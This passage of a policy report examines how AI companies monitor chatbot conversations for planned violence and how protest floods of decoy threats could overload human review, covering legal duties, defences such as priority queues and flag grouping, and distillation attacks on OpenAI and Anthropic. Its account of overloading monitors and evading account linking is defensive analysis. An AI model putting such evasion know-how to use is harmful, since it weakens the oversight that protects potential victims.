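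Flooding could still lead officials who punish everyone the system flags to arrest the participants, or uninvolved people whose names appear in the decoys. If the company uses the same reviewers for political speech and planned violence, flooding the search for political speech would also delay the search for planned violence.

Greater precision makes a search for planned violence easier to defend, because fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but it makes a search for political critics more dangerous. Searches for murder plots produce many false alarms because such plots are rare. Political opinions are far more common, so false alarms would do little to protect critics.

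Some users who objected in August 2025 feared that the first kind of search would grow into the second. That fear is a good reason to demand firm limits, but disrupting a search that is still narrow is dangerous even if the search might later expand.

### What makes monitoring legitimate

Six requirements follow from these arguments, and several of them also appear in data protection law. The table applies them to the two searches.

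| Requirement | Search for planned violence | Search for political speech |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | Prevent serious physical harm | Identify opinions, with no natural limit |
| Lawful basis | Protection of life may provide one | Hard to find in a democracy, where most of this speech is lawful |
| Notice | Can explain the purpose and consequences without revealing every detection rule | May itself deter lawful speech |
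| Proportionality | Depends on the errors, the harm prevented and how many people the company reports | Fails even if the search is accurate |
| Appeal | Can correct a misread joke or story | Cannot help a user who really holds the opinion |
| Outside scrutiny | Can compare referrals with their outcomes | Can confirm accuracy without making the purpose acceptable |

A search is therefore legitimate only if it has both a good purpose and fair procedures. If a company searches for murder plots but hides its criteria, offers no appeal and lets nobody check its errors, users cannot verify that the search is as narrow as the company claims.

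Appeals work better against bans than against referrals to the police. A user can ask a company to restore an account, but by the time someone learns of a referral, the police may already have arrived. For referrals, most of the protection has to come before the decision, through a clear threshold and careful review.

### Duties in law and proposals

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which is to notify the police when a risk is imminent and credible, so a convincing decoy might oblige a company to make a report that its own policy would not require. The Act does not require companies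 to search everything for such information, and it forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor.

The same law requires services to explain their moderation rules, give reasons for restrictions and publish regular reports, with exemptions for small companies. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The law defines a hosting service as one that stores information at a user's request. That may cover saved chats, but the definition fits social networks and web hosts better, so it is not obvious that it covers private chatbot conversations. The General Data Protection Regulation applies more clearly. It requires companies to have a lawful basis and a specified purpose for processing personal data, to notify users, and to use no more data than the purpose needs.

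The US Stored Communications Act lets the services it covers give the government the contents of communications if they believe in good faith that disclosure is needed because of an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It does not require those services to look for threats or report them. The federal duty to report child sexual abuse material is separate and much narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents but does not create a general duty to report dangerous users.

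The See Something, Say Something Online Act, which senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, would have gone much further. It would have required online services to report suspicious messages about serious crimes to the Department of Justice or risk losing legal protection for what their users post. Congress did not pass it. Such a law would give companies a strong reason to report doubtful cases, so a noise campaign could shift much of the burden it creates to the police.

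Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also permits emergency disclosures without requiring them. A company may share personal information without consent with someone who needs it because of a threat to a person's life, health or security. It must then notify the person whose information it shared, in writing and without delay. As in the United States, a separate law requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material.

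Canada's Online Harms Act, proposed by the government in 2024, would have required large social media services to publish plans for reducing harmful content, but it would not have covered private messaging. The bill lapsed in January 2025, a year before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. After the shooting, OpenAI described looser referral criteria to Canada's minister, but these are company policy, which OpenAI could change without a vote in Parliament.

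## Designing misuse detection that withstands protest

The law leaves most details of misuse monitoring to AI companies, so their design choices will largely determine how much damage a noise campaign can do. In the severe version of the hypothetical flood, reviewers received 4,181 cases a day but could read only 500, so they saw only about 10 of the 81 real threats. Several changes could help them see more of the real threats, but each has drawbacks.

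### Limiting the harms searched for

Each additional harm a company searches for adds false alarms. Suppose a company runs ten searches, each for a different harm such as violence or fraud, and each wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. If the searches err independently, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. Out of 100 million harmless conversations a day, that is nearly a million false alarms, compared with 100,000 from a single search.

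Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. This makes the monitoring easier to narrow, because the company can change or drop one classifier without changing the others. It can also give each harm its own queue and reviewers, so that decoys about one subject do not delay cases about another. Pawlick and Zhu's game between users and a data collector suggests that narrower monitoring would also remove some of the reasons to protest.

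If monitoring covers only a fixed list of harms, nobody looks for the ones left out, and companies can't list every harm in advance. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that it could not predict all abusive uses of its services and therefore watched for new trends. A workable compromise is to limit what reaches people instead of what software examines. The software could respond to most harms automatically, for example by refusing to answer, and only a short, published list of grave harms would lead to human review or a referral. This would not satisfy users who object to any scanning.

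### Judging conversations and conduct

Anyone can type alarming words, but a decoy message rarely comes with the history of a real plan. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can check whether the user has returned to the same target for weeks, asked about that person's movements or mentioned buying a weapon. OpenAI's reviewers already get this kind of context. A protester's mock threat would often be the only threat in an account otherwise used for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes and doing homework.

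Reading the context around a flagged passage takes time. Suppose a whole conversation takes ten minutes to read and the flagged passage alone takes two. The staff who read 500 conversations a day could then skim 2,500 passages, and in the severe flood they would see about 48 real threats instead of 10. But with so little context, they would struggle to tell threats from decoys and might dismiss many of the 48. A company could have a reasoning model read each conversation in full and pick out the relevant passages for the reviewer. That would save time, but the reviewer would depend on the model's selection.

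The stronger objection is about privacy, because a company has to store and analyse weeks of conversations to recognise a pattern over that time. People who protest against scanning would therefore get more of it. The company could reduce the intrusion by reviewing past conversations only after one is flagged, and only over a fixed period. It would still see only what the user types or uploads, so it could not check whether a gun the user mentions exists.

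### Matching the evidence to the sanction

Mistakenly referring a user to the police may bring armed officers to their door, which is far worse than the brief annoyance of a mistaken warning. Heavier sanctions should therefore require more evidence, and more still when protesters are flooding the monitoring system with decoy messages.

Suppose a company wants at least half of the people it reports to be real threats. On an ordinary day in the invented example, the reviewers' queue contains 81 real threats and 100 false alarms. To justify a report, the evidence in a conversation must be about 1.2 times as likely to come from a real threat as from a false alarm (100 divided by 81). In the severe flood, the number of false alarms rises to 4,100 and the required ratio to about 51. A message that would just justify a report on an ordinary day is far too weak during the flood.

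Waiting for more evidence can lead to deaths. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI has faced pressure to report more users, some of it from inside the company. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) cites articles in The Wall Street Journal and The Verge, both from 2 May, about employees who warned that OpenAI was failing to report violent threats.

The acceptable share of harmless people among those a company reports need not be one half. When the possible harm is a killing, the company might reasonably accept that most of the people it reports are harmless. But it should choose that share deliberately, and a fixed rule about wording would let the share change whenever decoys filled the queue.

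### Keeping reviewers in reserve

A company can also reserve part of its review capacity for the most serious cases. Suppose that 20 of the 81 real threats are especially serious because they name a victim and describe preparations. Software sends 16 of these to a priority queue, along with 2 per cent of the 4,100 false alarms. A reserve of 100 readings a day covers all 98 cases in that queue. If reviewers instead spent all 500 daily readings on cases chosen at random, they would see only two or three of the 20. With the 400 readings left after the priority queue, reviewers can check about a tenth of the other cases and find about six more real threats.

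The plan depends on how well the software ranks cases. If 10 per cent of the false alarms looked serious enough for the priority queue, the queue would hold 426 cases, and the reserve would cover only about four of the 16 real ones.

On an ordinary day the reserve delays nobody, because the other reviewers can read 400 cases and only 181 arrive. It still costs the pay of about two full-time reviewers, since 100 readings at ten minutes each take almost 17 hours. On quiet days these reviewers could reread cases that colleagues had dismissed, which would also show how often reviewers make mistakes.

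Ranking cases by how serious they appear favours explicit threats, so dangerous users who never mention a target, a means and a time would end up in the slow queue. A company could use part of the reserve to review a random selection from that queue, so that no type of case goes entirely unread.

### Grouping related flags

People who follow the same instructions tend to write similar things, as the callers to the VOICE hotline did. Software can group flagged conversations by content, and reviewers can read a few from each group.

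Suppose the 4,000 decoys in the severe flood form 40 groups of 100, and reviewers read five from each group. They would read 200 decoys plus the 181 other cases, for a total of 381, which is within their capacity of 500. If all 81 real threats stay outside the groups, reviewers would read them all.

The danger is that the software mistakes a real threat for part of the campaign. If a group of 100 contains one real threat, reviewers who read five items at random have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it. They would have a 12 per cent chance if they ignored the groups and picked items at random from the whole queue. The next table shows how the odds change when a group contains more real threats.

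| Real threats in a group of 100 | Chance that five readings include at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 50 | 97% |

Reading five items from a group is enough to establish what it mostly contains, but is likely to miss an exception. Grouping still finds more threats overall than random reading unless the software misplaces about 75 of the 81. However, the threats most likely to be misplaced are those that sound like the decoys, so those may still be missed.

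Reviewers can improve their odds of finding a real threat by choosing which five conversations to read. The conversation that differs most from its group is worth reading first, such as one that names a private individual or follows weeks of messages about the same person. If this ordering put a real threat among the first five half the time, the chance of reading it would rise from 5 to 50 per cent. When a sample does contain a real threat, reviewers should read the rest of the group. That takes 95 more readings, and the example leaves 119 to spare, enough for one such group a day.

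Reviewers should also never close a case because of its group membership. Membership can move a conversation down the queue, but any conversation that qualifies for the priority queue on its own evidence should still go there. Grouping saves less work when the groups are smaller. With 400 groups of ten, reading even one conversation per group would take 400 readings, and reviewers have room for only 319 beyond the ordinary cases.

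### Linking accounts that act together

Grouping messages is easier if a company can recognise accounts that act together. AI companies have identified such accounts on a large scale to counter distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Distillation can be legitimate, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to copy their models this way.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

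The 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over two days, fewer than each participant sends in the invented flood. A company can therefore find a common pattern among thousands of accounts that each do very little. But OpenAI took almost four weeks to get from the first signs to full disruption, while the severe flood would leave nearly 15,000 cases unread in four days.

The figure of 15,000 is the number of users who matched a pattern, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of them matched it by accident. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but Johnson noted that it cited no technical evidence for this.

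Volunteers would probably be harder to link than accounts under common control. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and request metadata. Protesters would pay with their own cards, connect from their own homes and write when they have time, and most would also have a long record of unrelated conversations.

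Anthropic found that another of the campaigns was harder to recognise as coordinated because it used several types of account. Anthropic also described a network of resellers that made detection harder by mixing distillation requests with unrelated ones. A protest would involve both varied accounts and mixed requests without anyone planning it.

A protest has to recruit in public, so a company can read the call to action, note the date and compare incoming messages with any suggested wording. A match in timing and wording may be enough to group the messages, but it is weak evidence about the senders. On the evening after a mass shooting, for example, thousands of strangers may ask a chatbot similar questions about guns.

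Technical signs can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Many people use a VPN because they dislike surveillance, and these people are the most likely to sympathise with a protest against it. A company would do better to use such signs to order its review queue and to base sanctions on what each person has done.

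### Responding without punishing dissent

A company that permanently banned or reported everyone who joined a noise campaign would confirm the protesters' worst suspicions, and would probably also punish people who weren't involved. But it still has a duty to keep working through the review queue.

The most important safeguard is that software never automatically refers anyone to the police based on words alone. A reviewer should first find something that makes the threat credible, such as preparations or a long fixation on one person, and should know about any public campaign whose wording the message matches. The reviewer must not require outside proof, because a chatbot company sees little outside the conversation, and a single detailed message may be credible by itself.

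Sanctions for participants can start small. After an apparent decoy, the company could first send the user an automatic notice to explain the problem, ask them to stop and tell them where to send objections. If the user continues, the company could pause the account for a day and then for a week, without deleting the user's conversations. It would reserve permanent bans for people whose accounts show real misuse.

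OpenAI already takes some of these steps. Its EU report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings before the company disables a service or terminates the account. For violence, though, OpenAI announced "zero tolerance" in April 2026 and said it aims to revoke access immediately when it finds a bannable offence. If a reviewer mistook a mock threat for a real one, OpenAI would revoke the sender's access without taking the milder steps first.

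OpenAI was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user might need support. If a user sounds desperate but not dangerous to others, it may be better to alert a friend than a police officer.

EU law takes a similar approach to people who abuse reporting systems. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, quoted in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, covers people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices or complaints to an online platform. The platform must assess each case individually and warn the person first, and may then stop processing their submissions only for a reasonable period. The rule concerns reports about other people's content, not conversations with a chatbot, but an AI company could apply the same idea by temporarily giving a protester's minor flags a low priority and leaving the account open. It would still have to examine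 any serious flags, since a protester can also be dangerous.

Mild sanctions deter few people. If the first warnings took effect only on the second day, the severe flood would already have left 3,681 cases unread. Graduated sanctions can shorten a campaign, but only spare capacity and good sorting can handle its first wave.

Suspensions also create appeals. If half of 50,000 participants appealed, the 25,000 appeals would equal more than 11 days of Anthropic's normal volume. A company can avoid much of this work by making first suspensions shorter than the time it takes to decide an appeal, and by lifting a whole group's suspensions at once when it discovers a mistake. Appeals against permanent bans need their own staff, separate from the people reading possible threats.

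Some users will not trust the company to judge its own decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, hears disputes about suspended accounts and removed content. In the year to March 2026, it covered Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A similar body for AI companies would need access to private conversations, so users would have to consent to each review.

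People also need a way to object that does not involve sending decoys. A company could open a public page for complaints about its monitoring, publish how many it receives and answer the main ones. Protesters could flood this page too, but a delay in answering complaints would endanger nobody, and software could group them by subject.

Such a page is useless if nobody replies. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form EU users fill in to report harmful ChatGPT content. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and held conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI responded to only one of their 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one account are a small sample, and the form was for harmful answers, not for objections to scanning. But a user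 who got no reply there would have little reason to expect one elsewhere.

### What companies can publish safely

A company could publish most of the figures that would let the public judge its monitoring without helping people avoid detection. It can fairly object to publishing its thresholds and lists of phrases, because users with bad intentions could adjust their wording. The same is true of its spare review capacity, since organisers could calculate how many participants they needed to exceed it.

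| Figure | What the public would learn | Main risk | Suitable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations scanned, flagged and read by people | How far the monitoring reaches | Low for totals | Every quarter |
| Share of reviewed flags dismissed, by broad type of harm | How often the software raises a false alarm | Low if categories are broad | Every quarter |
| Warnings, suspensions, bans and successful appeals | How severe and how reliable sanctions are | Low | Every quarter |
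| Referrals and what followed | Whether reports identify real danger | Small numbers may identify a person | Once a year, by region |
| Spare capacity and current waiting times | How close the system is to overload | Helps organisers plan a flood | Outside auditors only |
| Thresholds and detection rules | Exactly what triggers a flag | Helps users avoid detection | Outside auditors only |

OpenAI already publishes outcomes in a closely related area, government requests for user data. According to its report for the second half of 2025, it received 224 requests for data other than conversation content and disclosed data in response to 146. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one, so it evidently considers even small numbers safe to release. OpenAI could publish a table of its own referrals to the police in the same form, with columns for cases closed without action,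 welfare checks, arrests, charges and convictions.

The company may not know what happened after a referral, because the police have no general duty to tell it. It could ask for the outcome whenever it makes a report and publish how many requests go unanswered. An arrest also doesn't prove that the referral was correct, and a case without an arrest may have ended well because an officer talked to the person in time.

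Precision is easier to measure than recall. Reviewers record which flags they confirm, and a second team can recheck a sample. Recall is harder to measure because missed threats are so rare. In the invented example, the automated checks miss 19 real threats among 100 million conversations, so someone would have to read more than five million unflagged conversations to expect to find one. No company could read that many, and its users would not want it to.

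A relative improvement does not show how accurate a classifier is. In the section of its 2024 report on accuracy and possible error rates, OpenAI wrote that a new version of its moderation model scored 42 per cent better in an internal test. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how much precision a classifier keeps as its recall rises and has a maximum of 1. A 42 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.28 or from 0.5 to 0.71, and classifiers with those final scores would perform very differently.

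Decoys would also lower the published precision, so companies should report precision separately for periods of known campaigns. Otherwise a successful defence could look like a failure, or a company could blame protesters for errors that its monitor makes every day.

### Testing the system under load

A load test would show how the monitoring performs during a flood before one happens. It could also measure recall at the human stage, because the company knows which test cases are severe.

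The company would first write two sets of simulated cases, one of harmless flags like those a protest might produce and one of severe cases that any competent reviewer should escalate. Each severe case carries a mark that reviewers can't see. A separate control system detects the mark and stops the case before anyone bans an account or calls the police. All names and accounts are fictional.

The company then adds the cases to the queue in stages, for example at twice, five times and twenty times the normal load. At each stage it records the share of severe cases that reviewers read, the share they judge correctly, and the waiting times for the typical case and the slowest cases. It includes the slowest cases because an average alone could hide a few severe cases that waited for days.

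The company can also use the results to compare designs. Suppose it hides 40 severe cases in a queue the size of the severe flood. Reviewers who read at random should find about five. With the priority queue described above, which caught 16 of 20 grave threats, they should find about 32. If they find only ten, the software ranks cases worse than the company assumed.

A small test can create false confidence. If reviewers read all 20 severe cases in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 cases the limit falls to 3 per cent, and with 300 to 1 per cent. The company could collect that many cases by combining several tests, as long as it does not change the system between them.

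The test must not delay the review of real threats. Simulated flags take up reviewers' time, so the company should bring in extra staff, protect the reserve for real cases and end the test as soon as real threats start to wait longer than usual. It is safer to use a copy of the queue and off-duty reviewers, although people who know that nothing is at stake may work differently. If tests are frequent, reviewers may also start to assume that an alarming message is only an exercise.

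The simulated cases may also differ from what real protesters or attackers write. A test will tend to overstate the company's performance if the company writes the cases, runs the queue and grades the result. An outside auditor could write some of the cases and choose the test date. In the CCDH test, a modest version of this, outsiders sent reports and counted the replies without warning the company.

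### Current practice and the missing data

Companies already use parts of most of these proposals. The table compares the proposals with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public statements and lists the figures an outsider would need to judge the result.

| Proposal | Current practice | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the harms searched for | Anthropic can run a separate classifier for each type of harm; both companies' rules cover many harms | Flags and precision for each harm |
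| Judge whole conversations | OpenAI's reviewers see context and patterns over time | Time per case; how often two reviewers agree |
| Require more evidence for heavier sanctions | OpenAI uses structured criteria before a referral; Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban | The criteria themselves; how their results change when the queue grows |
| Keep a reserve | OpenAI limits in-depth investigations to a small share of cases; neither company has described a reserve | Review capacity and waiting times |
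| Group flags and link accounts | Both companies link accounts in distillation cases | Whether they group flags about violence; how often they link the wrong people |
| Offer prompt appeals | Both companies accept appeals | Waiting times; OpenAI's worldwide totals |
| Publish referral outcomes | OpenAI has published one quarterly total | Outcomes, countries and the number of cases considered |
| Test under load | Neither company has published such a test | Share of severe cases read, and how fast |

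Some existing figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service. The totals therefore don't show how many users only saw a message and how many temporarily lost access, the distinction that matters most for graduated sanctions. The letter also says that when one piece of content leads to several actions, the company counts each one separately. Anthropic says that its EU report omits the parts of Claude.ai that fall outside the Digital Services Act, and that the official format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

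On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which subjects it to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. An auditor could in principle examine review capacity and waiting times without publishing them.

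It is uncertain whether the duties will cover the monitoring of private conversations. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and most people's chats do not necessarily involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one. If the Commission limits the duties to search, auditors may learn how ChatGPT selects news sources but not how its reviewers handle threats.
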